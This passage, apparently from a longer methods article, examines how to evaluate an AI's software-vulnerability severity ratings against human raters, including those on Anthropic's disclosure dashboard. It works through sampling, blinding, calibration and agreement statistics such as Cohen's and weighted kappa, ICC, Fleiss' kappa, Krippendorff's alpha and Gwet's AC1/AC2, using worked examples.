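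Missing preconditions cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Temporal also judged the damage to be slight, with no loss of confidentiality and a low loss of integrity and availability. Under the CVSS 3.1 formula, a flaw that does this much damage scores at most 7.2, which is high rather than critical, even if anyone on the internet can exploit it without an account. If Claude followed CVSS, its critical rating must therefore have assumed greater damage. Telling Claude about workflow IDs and server settings might have lowered its rating, but Claude and Temporal would probably still have disagreed about how bad it is to delete another customer's workflows. Anthropic's original record of the finding has no rating from an outside firm, so the case counts in Echo's comparison but could not count in one based on firms' ratings.

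The second example is a flaw in MinIO, a program for storing large amounts of data across several machines. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42600* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that an attacker could use it to read files outside the folders MinIO is supposed to use. The attacker must already hold the cluster's root token, a credential that the machines use to trust each other. A copy of Anthropic's record kept by Vulners, a vulnerability search service, lists ratings of critical from Claude, high from the outside firm, and medium from MinIO.

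A single judgment about what access the attacker needs can produce most of that spread. Under version 3.1, a flaw that exposes all of a system's secrets over the network, and does nothing else, scores 7.5 (high) if the attacker needs no prior access and 4.9 (medium) if the attacker needs administrator-like privileges. An evaluator would record an error of one band for Claude with the firm as the reference, and two bands with MinIO as the reference. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-BRQZSDGZ · minio/minio* (2026) records that the company withdrew the finding in August, so anyone repeating Echo's count needs a dated copy of the data.

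The three kinds of human rater also had different jobs. According to Anthropic, the firms, unlike Claude, take each project's own severity rules into account, which is why their ratings tend to be lower. Maintainers know those rules best, but they also have to fix the flaw and may have reason to prefer a lower band. For reports made from January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of publishing details after 30 days for critical and high flaws and after 45 days for others. Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when they disagree about severity, so a lower rating can give a maintainer 15 more days before publication. There is no evidence that any maintainer has lowered a rating for this reason, but an evaluator who uses maintainers as the reference should know about this incentive.

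It is also unclear whether everyone was rating the same thing. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines severity as the assessor's rating of impact but gives no criteria for the four bands. The Temporal record has no CVSS vector, and Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, complained in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the whole ledger omits them. Garrity added that the assessors may have used different standards.

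To give the AI and the human raters the same context, an evaluator can give the AI the project's severity rules and a description of how people normally deploy the software, which tests whether the AI can apply them. Or the evaluator can ask the human raters to ignore those rules and score the code under its least favourable reasonable configuration, which tests whether the AI understands the flaw. Both tests are legitimate, but if only the humans have the rules, a disagreement may come from missing information rather than a mistake by the AI.

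### Whether the reviewers saw Claude's answer

Anthropic records Claude's rating before any outside review, so the firms cannot have influenced it. Claude's rating may have influenced the firms, because Anthropic doesn't say in its announcements, dashboard or glossary whether reviewers saw Claude's band before choosing their own. In May the company wrote that reviewers "re-assess" severity, which could describe either arrangement. Some titles on the November dashboard contain the rating, such as one that begins "Critical vulnerability (cvss 9.8)". A reviewer who received the finding under that title would have known Claude's rating, but somebody may have written the title after the review.

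People's judgments tend to move towards an answer they have already seen, an effect called anchoring. Suppose reviewers working blind would match the AI on 60% of findings. If they see its band first and adopt it in half of the cases where they would have disagreed, agreement rises to 80% although neither side has become more accurate. In general, if reviewers switch in a share *s* of their disagreements, blind agreement of *a* becomes *a* + (1 − *a*)*s*. Anchoring probably did not cause the whole gap between Echo's 48% and April's 89%. If the underlying rate had been 48% in both, reviewers would have had to switch in nearly four out of five disagreements to reach 89%.

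In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 high-school students to decide whether knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. In the AI condition, each student recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final diagnosis. Students changed 243 of 2,550 decisions, almost 10%, after seeing the AI's answer. Security professionals know more about their field than these students knew about X-rays, so the effect may be a different size for them.

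The same procedure would work for severity ratings. A reviewer needs to know where the flaw is and how to trigger it, but doesn't need Claude's band, its score or its description of the consequences. Hiding only the band is not enough, because a description that dwells on the worst outcome can lead a rater towards a high score. Feng and colleagues found this effect in language models. Once the reviewer has submitted a rating, the evaluator can reveal the AI's report and allow a second rating. The evaluator would use the first rating to measure agreement, and the change between the two to measure the AI's influence. That influence may be useful if the AI noticed something the reviewer had missed.

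### Sampling and repetition

According to the 22 May dashboard, people had reviewed 1,900 of Anthropic's 23,019 findings. If that total includes the 1,752 reviewed findings that Claude had rated high or critical, only about 148 were rated medium or low. That would mean reviewers had checked 28% of the findings in the upper two bands and less than 1% of the 16,817 in the lower two. Focusing on the upper bands makes sense for fixing dangerous flaws quickly, but it is a poor way to validate the ratings, because reviewers would rarely check a critical flaw that Claude had wrongly rated medium or low.

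Skewed sampling also distorts the overall agreement figure. Suppose reviewers would agree with an AI on 85% of its high and critical ratings and 60% of its medium and low ones. If its findings were split between these two groups as Claude's were in May, overall agreement would be 67%. A sample split the way May's reviews were would give 83%.

A better design draws findings at random from every band the AI assigned, perhaps 150 from each, and reports agreement for each band separately. For an overall figure, the evaluator weights each band's result by its share of all findings. Random sampling also limits how many critical flaws the AI could have rated too low, though the limit is loose at this sample size. If reviewers checked 150 random findings from Claude's lower two bands and none deserved to be critical, the true share could still be around 2%, or more than 300 critical flaws among the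 16,817. Reviewers also need a way to answer "not a real flaw" or "cannot tell", and the evaluator should report those answers instead of dropping them.

Each finding apparently went to only one of the six firms, so there is no way to tell whether two firms would agree with each other more or less often than a firm agrees with Claude. Without that comparison, an 88% agreement rate could be impressive or disappointing. Having two firms independently rate even 200 findings would provide the comparison. The evaluator should also assign findings to firms at random. Otherwise, if a strict firm happens to receive one kind of software, its strictness will look like a difference between kinds of software.

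Raters should also rate some items again after a delay, since the scorers in the study by Wunder and colleagues often changed their own bands. The AI needs repeat ratings too. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026), four models each rated the severity of the same 240 web requests, mostly attacks, twice on a five-level scale. Depending on the model, the two ratings were identical for only 71% to 82% of requests.

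A model's inconsistency between runs limits how often it can agree with any fixed set of labels. If a model gives its most common answer to an item with probability *m*, two independent runs match at least *m*² of the time. A model whose runs match 71% of the time can therefore agree with the reference labels at most about 84% of the time, the square root of 0.71. The models in this study matched the experts' labels on 35% to 55% of requests, far below that limit, so randomness was not their main problem. An evaluator should still decide beforehand whether the first run or the most common answer from several runs counts as the AI's rating, because choosing afterwards makes it possible to pick the better result.

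### Recording judgments and reasons

A band alone does not show why two raters differ, and it can hide the difference, as it did for the runC flaw. A score can hide one too. The NVD publishes comparisons of its own CVSS judgments with those of the organisations that register flaws. In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Apache Software Foundation as of 06/02/2026* (2026), the NVD and Apache agreed on six of the eight judgments for one flaw. Apache chose no effect on integrity and a low effect on availability, while the NVD chose the reverse. The formula weights integrity and availability equally, so both sets of judgments score 8.2.

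The NVD also writes a short reason beside each difference, such as "No availability impact". Reasons help an evaluator sort disagreements into types. For example, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-46406* explains why the company gave 6.8 to a flaw in the coding tool Claude Code when NIST gave 6.1. The flaw exposes the tool's responses to other users of the same computer, and Red Hat rated the loss of confidentiality as high because those responses may contain passwords and keys. A reader can check whether that is plausible. Without these reasons, the difference of 0.7 would look like noise.

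Collecting this information adds little work for reviewers, since a CVSS scorer must make the eight judgments anyway. The information is more useful if raters also note which facts they assumed, because a missing fact needs a different fix from an unclear rule. The AI should fill in the same form, because if it gave only a band while the humans gave a vector, the source of the disagreement would again be hidden.

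### A blind panel can still be a weak reference

Baltay and colleagues collected their reference ratings much as described above. They first scored the students' diagnoses against labels from a public collection of knee X-rays. When those labels looked doubtful, they asked one qualified radiologist and two trainee radiologists to grade the same 50 images from 0 (no osteoarthritis) to 4 (severe). The three readers did not see the old labels, the AI's output, the students' answers or each other's grades. The researchers mixed in ten extra images likely to be borderline, so that the readers would not simply sort every image into healthy or diseased. The readers discussed their disagreements only after grading.

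The readers' initial kappa (0 is chance level) was only 0.18 on the five grades and 0.38 on healthy versus diseased. They were within one grade of each other on 84% of comparisons. After discussion, they put 23 of the 50 images in grade 1 (doubtful).

The choice of reference affected the study's main result. Against the public labels, AI help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain. When the researchers used the panel's grades instead and left out the 23 doubtful images, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that was significant in a secondary test but not in the main analysis. Most of this change came from removing images rather than correcting labels, since the old labels also gave a small, non-significant gain on the 27 remaining images. The apparent benefit had come largely from the doubtful images, where the AI moved students towards the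 public label.

Blinding protects ratings from outside influence but does not make them accurate, and Baltay and colleagues say that their data cannot settle whether the panel's standard or that of the public labels is closer to the truth. The panel graded more severely on average, so it may just have applied the scale differently. Its discussion was also inconsistent, since some images with identical sets of initial grades received different final ones.

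Evaluators of an AI that rates software flaws should calculate its results against each defensible reference, such as the firms' ratings and the maintainers' ratings, and keep the unclear cases visible. If the AI does well against only one reference, the result mostly reflects the choice of reference. Whether and how to combine several raters' ratings into one label is a separate decision.

### What calibration proves

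Raters often disagree because they understand the scale differently, so evaluators commonly calibrate them by having them score some items, compare answers, agree on what each level means, and score again. Sun and colleagues reported how much their raters agreed at each stage. For each of the 240 web requests, three security specialists rated how well an explanation captured the attacker's intent and how severe the attack was.

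| Stage | Weighted kappa, intent | Weighted kappa, severity |
|---|---|---|
| First round, independent | 0.22–0.41 | 0.71–0.80 |
| After defining anchor examples | 0.53–0.65 | not reported |
| After feedback and discussion | 0.93–0.97 | not reported |

The ratings of intent became much more consistent. The severity ratings were fairly consistent from the start, perhaps because each of the five levels came with written example scenarios.

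The middle stage is encouraging because clearer definitions roughly doubled agreement, which suggests that much of the early disagreement was about what the scale meant. The jump to 0.93 and above shows much less, because by then the raters had discussed their answers. They could have reached the same label by understanding the rule better, remembering what the group had decided, or giving in to the most confident person in the room. All three would raise kappa, but only the first would help them rate a new item. Sun and colleagues treat the final figures as a description of convergence, not as evidence of reliability.

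As evidence of reliability, the paper reports that a fourth specialist checked 200 of the labels and reached a weighted kappa of 0.82 on severity. This is a better test because the fourth specialist had not taken part in the discussions. It would be stronger still if the paper stated that this specialist rated the items without seeing the existing labels, because seeing a label can anchor a rater's judgment, just as seeing an AI's rating can.

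Even perfect agreement on new items would show only that the ratings are reliable, not that they are valid. The CVSS users in the study by Wunder and colleagues could probably have learned to agree on Scope in an afternoon, but if the trainer had taught the majority's answer, they would sometimes have agreed on a wrong answer.

Calibration is still worth doing, as long as the evaluator keeps the stages separate. The raters should practise on items that are not in the test, write down the rules they agree on, and then rate the test items independently. The evaluator should publish the agreement figure from that independent round. The raters can then discuss their ratings to produce final labels, but the evaluator should keep the original ratings. The AI should also receive the written rules, since the human raters have them.

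### Rating the action instead of the severity

Some disagreements about severity disappear if raters answer the question of what the organisation should do next. SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), the CERT/CC method introduced earlier, works this way. An organisation that runs the software answers four questions: whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how exposed the system is to attackers, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much harm a successful attack would do to people and to the organisation's work. Each question has two to four possible answers, and a table assigns every combination to one of the four actions, from defer to immediate, without using weights or a decimal score.

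The Temporal flaw looks less contentious in these terms. The public entry reproduced in Arawa's *CVE-2026-5199* (2026) lists three SSVC answers: no known exploitation, no automation, and partial technical impact, meaning that the attacker does not gain full control. Someone who thinks the flaw is critical and someone who thinks it is low could both accept the first answer. They might also accept the second, because an attacker has to know or guess workflow IDs. They would then disagree only about how much harm an attack could do, which depends on whose workflows are at risk.

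A security firm can judge whether attackers can automate an attack, but only the organisation running the affected servers knows how exposed they are and what would happen if they stopped. This limits who can serve as a reference rater. Two organisations can correctly choose different actions for the same flaw, so an evaluator has to give the AI and the human raters the same description of a particular organisation. The evaluator also has to fix a date, because exploitation can begin overnight. Without those details, the evaluator can learn little about the AI from a mismatch in the chosen action.

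There is little published evidence on whether people agree when they use SSVC. CERT/CC tested an early version by having its designers rate nine vulnerabilities, first as a supplier and then as an organisation running the software. The raters worked from the same fact sheets but had no written guidance on choosing between the answers. They found that shared facts were not enough to remove the ambiguity and revised the method. Nine hand-picked cases rated by the scheme's designers can reveal a badly worded question, but they cannot show how often ordinary analysts would choose the same action. A study of an AI that uses SSVC would have to measure that first, by having several people in each organisation answer each question separately before they look up the action.

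## Computing kappa, weighted kappa and the statistics for many raters

The 88.0% agreement between Claude and the outside security firms comes from a table on Anthropic's dashboard of 2 November 2026. It covers 1,868 findings, each with one band from Claude and one from a firm. Every common agreement statistic for two raters can be calculated from its 16 cells. (Anthropic did not draw the findings at random, so the results describe only these findings.)

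| Claude's band | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 302 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 1,128 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 404 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 34 |
| Total | 189 | 1,222 | 402 | 55 | 1,868 |

### Exact agreement, chance agreement and kappa

The diagonal from top left to bottom right holds the findings that Claude and the firm put in the same band. There are 170 + 1,079 + 367 + 27 = 1,643 of them, or 1,643 / 1,868 = 88.0% of the total.

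Some of that agreement would occur even if the two sets of ratings were unrelated. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a teaching page on agreement, has an example in which two observers agree on 68% of cases although their ratings are independent. Two raters who both use the same category most of the time will often choose it for the same case by chance.

Chance agreement is the agreement we would expect if Claude and the firms had kept their overall rating habits but assigned the bands without regard to the flaws. The term does not mean that anybody guessed. Claude rated 1,128 of 1,868 findings high (60.4%) and the firms rated 1,222 high (65.4%), so both would have said high for 0.604 × 0.654 = 39.5% of findings. The same calculation gives 1.6% for critical, 4.7% for medium and 0.05% for low. Before rounding, the four add up to a chance agreement of 45.8%.

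Cohen (1960), in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, introduced kappa to measure how far two raters get beyond that level:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the dashboard, kappa is (0.880 − 0.458) / (1 − 0.458) = 0.78, so agreement between Claude and the firms was 78% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A negative kappa means the raters agreed less often than chance would predict.

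### Weighting disagreements by their size

In Cohen's original kappa, a finding that one rater calls critical and the other high counts as much as one that they call critical and low. *Agreement Coefficients for Ordinal, Interval and Ratio Data*, a handbook chapter, gives the example of men classified by weight. Most researchers would think it worse to confuse obese with underweight than obese with overweight, but the original kappa makes no distinction. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, therefore added a weight for each kind of disagreement:

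weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement × weights, summed) / (chance disagreement × weights, summed)

If every disagreement has a weight of 1, weighted kappa equals the original kappa. Linear weights equal the number of bands by which the two ratings differ, so they are 1, 2 and 3 on a four-band scale. Quadratic weights are the squares of those numbers, so they are 1, 4 and 9. Some authors divide all the weights by the largest one, which doesn't affect the result.

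The chance column below is calculated from the row and column totals. By chance, 302 × 55 / 1,868 = 8.89 findings would be rated critical by Claude and low by the firm, and 34 × 189 / 1,868 = 3.44 would be rated low by Claude and critical by the firm. Together, that is 12.33 findings three bands apart.

| Bands apart | Findings observed | Findings expected by chance | Linear weight | Quadratic weight |
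|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,643 | 856.41 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 186 | 837.94 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 22 | 161.32 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 17 | 12.33 | 3 | 9 |

With linear weights, the observed disagreement is 186 + 2 × 22 + 3 × 17 = 281 and the chance disagreement is 837.94 + 2 × 161.32 + 3 × 12.33 = 1,197.6, so linear weighted kappa is 1 − 281 / 1,197.6 = 0.77. With quadratic weights, the observed disagreement is 186 + 4 × 22 + 9 × 17 = 427 and the chance disagreement is 837.94 + 4 × 161.32 + 9 × 12.33 = 1,594.2, so quadratic weighted kappa is 1 − 427 / 1,594.2 = 0.73.

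Quadratic kappa is the lowest because 17 findings were rated three bands apart. Compared with chance, disagreements of one or two bands were much rarer, but three-band disagreements were slightly more common. These 17 make up less than 1% of the findings but 36% of the quadratic disagreement (153 of 427). Without them, the original, linear and quadratic kappas would be 0.79, 0.80 and 0.82, so the order would be reversed.

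In 14 of the 17, Claude rated the finding critical and a firm rated it low. Only eight findings went from critical to medium, which should have been the more common change if the firms were just a little stricter than Claude. A firm may have judged the bug to be real but outside what the project promises to protect against. Anthropic counts such bugs as valid, but a firm applying the project's own rules might well put one in the lowest band. An evaluator should read these 17 reports individually, whichever weights the study uses.

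In small studies without extreme disagreements, unweighted kappa is commonly the lowest of the three versions and quadratic kappa the highest. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters placed seven items on a four-point feasibility scale. They agreed on five and differed by one point on the other two. Unweighted kappa was 0.53, linear kappa 0.63 and quadratic kappa 0.74. Since no disagreement exceeded one point, the heavier weights left the observed disagreement unchanged and increased only the disagreement expected by chance, which raised kappa. The study's instructions to raters had specified quadratic weights before anyone compared the ratings. Without such a commitment, a researcher could calculate all three and report the highest.

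Linear and quadratic weights are both reasonable choices. *Analysis of the weighted kappa and its maximum with Markov moves* (2020) notes that linear kappa is a weighted average of the kappas obtained by splitting the scale in two at each possible point, such as critical against everything else, or high and above against medium and below. Linear weights therefore suit severity bands, which organisations often use as cut-offs for deadlines. Quadratic weights suit cases where one miss of three bands does much more harm than three misses of one band. They also make kappa nearly equal to the intraclass correlation.

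Quadratic kappa can be higher even when exact agreement is lower. *Will It Teach as Intended?* (Riahi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI model's ratings of chatbot replies with human ratings on a four-point scale. Across 232 pairs of ratings, exact agreement was 76.7%, well below the dashboard's, but quadratic kappa was 0.81. Even if every disagreement was by a single point, a kappa of 0.81 requires the average squared difference expected by chance to be at least 1.2, compared with 0.85 for the dashboard. Their ratings must have been more spread out over the scale. Kappa rose to 0.88 after the researchers refined their instructions to the model, but they measured it on the same replies they had used to find the problems, so agreement on new replies might be lower.

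The weights also affect how precisely a sample determines kappa. If the dashboard's findings were a random draw, the 95% interval would be about 0.75 to 0.80 for the original kappa and about 0.68 to 0.78 for the quadratic version. The quadratic interval is nearly twice as wide because a few extreme cases strongly affect the result. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt give the formulas for these intervals in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, which corrected earlier formulas that usually made the intervals too wide.

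### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) was designed for numerical scores, such as CVSS scores from 0 to 10. It estimates how much of the variation in the scores comes from differences between the items rather than from differences between the raters. A common version, called ICC(2,1), is for a set of raters who all score every item and who represent a larger pool of possible raters:

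ICC(2,1) = (BMS − EMS) / (BMS + (h − 1) × EMS + (h / n) × (JMS − EMS))

Here *h* is the number of raters and *n* is the number of items. BMS measures how much the average score varies from item to item, JMS how much it varies from rater to rater, and EMS the remaining variation. If the dashboard's bands are numbered from 1 for low to 4 for critical, and the firms count as one rater, BMS is 0.736, JMS is 6.27 and EMS is 0.111. The ICC is then 0.732, the same as quadratic kappa to three decimal places.

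According to Warrens (2014), in *Corrected Zegers-ten Berge Coefficients Are Special Cases of Cohen's Weighted Kappa*, Fleiss and Cohen showed in 1973 that quadratic weighted kappa and the ICC are the same for large samples, and quadratic weights have been the most popular choice since then. Like the ICC, a quadratic kappa for severity bands is calculated on the numbers 1 to 4, which treats the steps between bands as equal.

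Researchers who report "the ICC" should say which one they mean. ICC(3,1) omits the last term of the formula, so it ignores any constant difference between the raters' averages. For the dashboard it is 0.74, close to the value with that term included, because Claude's average is only 0.08 of a band above the firms'. The two versions can differ widely when one rater is much harsher than the other. A third type, ICC(1,1), is for studies in which different people rate different items, so a rater's harshness can't be separated from ordinary noise.

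All these versions describe a single rating, and each has a counterpart that describes the average of several. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators graded answers from 0 to 4. One annotator's grade had a reliability of 0.57, while the panel's average grade had a reliability of 0.80. If the raters' errors are independent, averaging *k* ratings raises a reliability of *r* to *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), so three raters at 0.57 would reach 0.80. A paper that reports only the higher number may lead readers to think that individual raters agreed well. Both numbers can also be high when the raters make the same errors.

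### Fleiss' kappa

Cohen's kappa needs two raters, each with their own band totals. If three or more people rate each flaw, or the raters change from flaw to flaw, an evaluator can use Fleiss' kappa, which the statistician Joseph Fleiss published in 1971. It uses the share of rater pairs that agree on each flaw. If *m* people rate a flaw and *r* of them choose a given band, that band contributes *r*(*r* − 1) agreeing pairs out of *m*(*m* − 1). The observed agreement is the average share over all flaws. To find the chance agreement, the evaluator pools all the ratings, works out each band's share of them, and adds up the squares of those shares. Cohen's formula then gives kappa from the observed and chance agreement.

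Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of the bands. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) shows the effect on real ratings. Three people scored answers from a chatbot that helps students with policy questions, on a scale from 0 to 2. On whether the answers were grounded in the source documents, Fleiss' kappa was 0.85 and ordinal Krippendorff's alpha was 0.89. Kappa was also lower than alpha on correctness, where the raters often split between 1 and 2.

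That paper also states that weighted kappa cannot be extended beyond two raters, and instead reports the average of the three pairs' weighted kappas. Warrens, however, describes that average as one way to extend it. Another way adds up the weighted disagreement of all the pairs, then divides the total by the disagreement expected by chance. The average is easy to explain but can hide one rater who disagrees with everybody, so each pair's value should accompany it.

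*Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* argues that several popular statistics packages, including SPSS, use a variance formula that is not valid for confidence intervals around Fleiss' kappa, and it proposes a replacement. An interval from older software may therefore be wrong even if the kappa is right.

### Krippendorff's alpha with three raters and a missing rating

Klaus Krippendorff developed alpha for studies in which people sort texts and other material into categories. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, explains that it works for any number of raters, with missing ratings, and for categories that are unordered, ordered or numerical. The basic form is

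alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Suppose three people rate five flaws, and rater C skips the third.

| Flaw | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | low | medium |
| 2 | medium | medium | medium |
| 3 | high | high | no rating |
| 4 | high | critical | high |
| 5 | critical | critical | critical |

The first step is to count the ratings. There are 14 in total: two low, four medium, four high and four critical. A flaw with only one rating would drop out here, because there would be nothing to compare it with.

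The next step is to count the disagreements. Each pair of different ratings on the same flaw counts as 1 / (*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of ratings that flaw received, so that flaws with many raters don't dominate. Flaw 1 has two low–medium pairs, A with C and B with C, which count as one half each and add up to 1. Flaw 4 has two high–critical pairs, which also add up to 1.

The ordinal version of alpha then gives each pair of bands a distance based on how many ratings lie between them. It counts the ratings in both bands and in any band between them, then subtracts half of the ratings in the pair itself. The distance from low to high is 2 + 4 + 4 − (2 + 4) / 2 = 7.

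| Pair of bands | Distance | Distance squared | Observed pairs | Product of the two bands' totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low–medium | 3 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| medium–high | 4 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| high–critical | 4 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| low–high | 7 | 49 | 0 | 8 |
| medium–critical | 8 | 64 | 0 | 16 |
| low–critical | 11 | 121 | 0 | 8 |

The observed disagreement is 1 × 9 + 1 × 16 = 25. Multiplying each product in the last column by its squared distance and adding the results gives 2,968. Alpha also has a small correction that multiplies the ratio by the number of ratings minus one:

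alpha = 1 − 13 × 25 / 2,968 = 0.89

Treating the bands as unordered sets every distance between different bands to 1, which gives an alpha of 1 − 13 × 2 / 72 = 0.64. Fleiss' kappa, adapted for the missing rating, is 0.63. The ordinal alpha is much higher because both disagreements are between neighbouring bands. If rater C had called flaw 1 critical instead of medium, ordinal alpha would have fallen to 0.42 and unordered alpha only to 0.63.

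Krippendorff's own example has four observers, 12 items and seven missing ratings. Alpha is 0.74 with unordered categories and 0.82 with ordered ones. In *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, Gwet (2015) calculated several statistics for the same data with unordered categories, which ranged only from 0.74 to 0.78. The 95% interval for alpha ran from 0.42 to 1, and from 0.31 to 1 once Gwet allowed for the possibility that different observers would have rated differently. A study with a dozen items would benefit far more from collecting more ratings than from choosing the ideal coefficient.

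A single study can use different distances for different questions. Oli, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, asked three medical experts to describe 100 images from inside the digestive tract. Alpha was 0.58 for how clear the view was (good, fair or none), using an ordinal distance, and 0.76 for the number of polyps, using a distance for counts. Krippendorff's usual thresholds are 0.667 for tentative conclusions and 0.80 for strong ones, according to *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026). By these thresholds, the experts agreed well enough to support tentative conclusions about the number of polyps but not about visibility.

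Gwet objects that the ordinal distances depend on the sample and have no straightforward interpretation. On the dashboard, where ordinal alpha is 0.77, the distance from medium to high is about 3.5 times the distance from low to medium. This is only because the raters used high so often and low so rarely, and the ratio doesn't measure how much worse a high flaw is. A second study with more low-severity flaws would use different distances, so its alpha would not be strictly comparable. Gwet proposes fixed weights instead. For four bands, these are 1, 3 and 6 for disagreements of one, two and three bands, which fall between linear and quadratic weights.

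Alpha can handle missing ratings, but the gaps can still matter. If a rater skipped flaws at random, little is lost. If reviewers never got to the flaws that looked minor, no formula can recover how well they would have agreed on those. The gaps in Anthropic's human ratings are probably of the second kind.

### Gwet's AC1 and AC2

Gwet's main complaint about kappa and alpha concerns chance agreement. Both assume, when calculating it, that all the ratings could have been assigned at random. Gwet argues that at most a small part of the ratings in a real study are guesses, so the calculation subtracts too much. His coefficient AC1 has the same form as kappa, with a different estimate of chance:

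chance agreement = Σ π(1 − π) / (q − 1)

Here π is the share of ratings in a band, averaged over the raters, and *q* is the number of bands. The estimate of chance agreement is highest when raters use all the bands equally and shrinks as ratings concentrate in one band. For the dashboard, it is 18%, compared with 45.8% for kappa, so AC1 is (0.880 − 0.180) / (1 − 0.180) = 0.85.

AC2 is the weighted version of AC1 for ordered bands, and it gives partial credit for near misses. Its chance estimate is AC1's multiplied by the total credit for all cells of the table, divided by the number of bands. With quadratic weights, a one-band disagreement gets 8/9 of full credit, a two-band disagreement 5/9 and a three-band disagreement nothing. The credits for the 16 cells add up to 11.56, and 11.56 / 4 = 2.89, so the dashboard's chance estimate rises from 18% to 52%. The observed agreement, including partial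 credit, is 97.5%. AC2 is then (0.975 − 0.520) / (1 − 0.520) = 0.95, compared with a quadratic kappa of 0.73 for the same 1,868 pairs. With linear weights, AC2 is 0.91.

AC1 and AC2 are common in clinical research. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) used them because kappa can be low when nearly all the items fall into one category. *ragR* (2026) notes that kappa is undefined if both raters give every item the same label, since its formula then divides zero by zero, while AC1 is still defined. When ratings are missing, AC1 and AC2 use items with a single rating to estimate chance agreement, whereas alpha discards those items.

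Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet's estimate is also an assumption. An AC2 of 0.95 does not mean the same thing as a kappa of 0.95, so papers should not compare one study's AC2 with another's kappa.

### Why rank correlation answers a different question

Some studies report a rank correlation between the AI's ratings and the experts'. Spearman's coefficient measures how closely two raters put the items in the same order. Kendall's tau, which *Metric Match* (2026) also describes, does so by comparing pairs of items. Both are 1 when the order is identical, even if the ratings differ.

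Suppose experts rate 30 flaws low, 30 medium and 30 high, and an AI rates every flaw one band higher. The two never agree on a rating, but the AI ranks the flaws in the same order as the experts.

| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.29 |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.18 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.57 |
| ICC(2,1), large sample | 0.57 |
| ICC(3,1) | 1 |
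| Spearman's correlation | 1 |

The example depends on the experts never rating a flaw critical. If they had, the AI would have had no higher band to choose, and some critical and high flaws would have tied. Quadratic kappa also penalizes these disagreements fairly lightly, giving a respectable 0.57 to two raters who disagree on every flaw.

*MAASAI* (2026), which describes an AI system for analysing astronomical data, gives the same warning about an automated judge that always scores one point below the human reviewers. It therefore reports exact agreement and quadratic kappa for the judge. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), examiners graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. For one pair, Spearman's correlation was 0.55 but weighted kappa was only 0.38, which could happen if one examiner marked more strictly than the other or used a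 wider range of marks.

Warrens takes the opposite view. He finds it peculiar that quadratic weights became standard solely because of their link to the ICC, when other coefficients have a more exact link to it, and suggests that researchers with ordinal data could use Spearman's correlation instead of weighted kappa. His mathematics is sound, but the proposal doesn't suit severity ratings. A band often triggers an action, such as setting a deadline or calling the engineer on duty. An AI that moved every medium to high would trigger these actions too early, and Spearman's correlation could not reveal it. Rank correlation is useful where a team works down a list from the top and the labels have no consequences, but four bands leave most flaws tied, so a finer score would test the order better.

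### Which statistic fits

All values below are for Anthropic's table, with the firms treated as one rater and the bands numbered 1 to 4 for statistics that require numeric ratings.

| Statistic | Value | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.78 | Two raters, and any wrong band is equally bad |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.77 | Two raters, and the bands act as cut-offs |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.73 | Two raters, and large misses are much worse than small ones |
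| ICC(2,1) | 0.73 | Numerical scores from two or more raters who all score every item |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.78 | Several interchangeable raters and unordered categories |
| Krippendorff's ordinal alpha | 0.77 | Several raters, ordered bands and some missing ratings |
| AC1 | 0.85 | Raters seldom guess, and one category dominates |
| AC2, quadratic weights | 0.95 | As for AC1, with ordered bands |
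| Spearman's correlation | 0.78 | Only the order of the items has consequences |

For an AI that assigns severity bands, linear weighted kappa is a sensible default when there is one human rating per flaw, and ordinal alpha when there are several. The evaluator should choose the statistic and weights before seeing the ratings, and publish all 16 counts in the table of bands so that readers who prefer another coefficient can calculate it.

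## Why the same ratings can give a high or a low kappa

Kappa for Anthropic's table is 0.78, but the same ratings can also correctly give 0.60, 0.68 or 0.86. The result depends on which findings the calculation includes and which bands it keeps separate.

### When most items share a band

If an evaluator keeps only the 1,373 findings that both Claude and the firm rated high or critical, exact agreement rises from 88.0% to 91%, but kappa falls from 0.78 to 0.68. Claude rated 80% of these findings high and the firms 87%, so two raters assigning ratings at random in those proportions would agree on 72% of them, compared with 46% in the full table. The subset also leaves out the distinction between high and medium, which Claude and the firms draw most consistently. Anthropic's dashboard lets visitors filter findings by severity, so such subsets are easy to produce.

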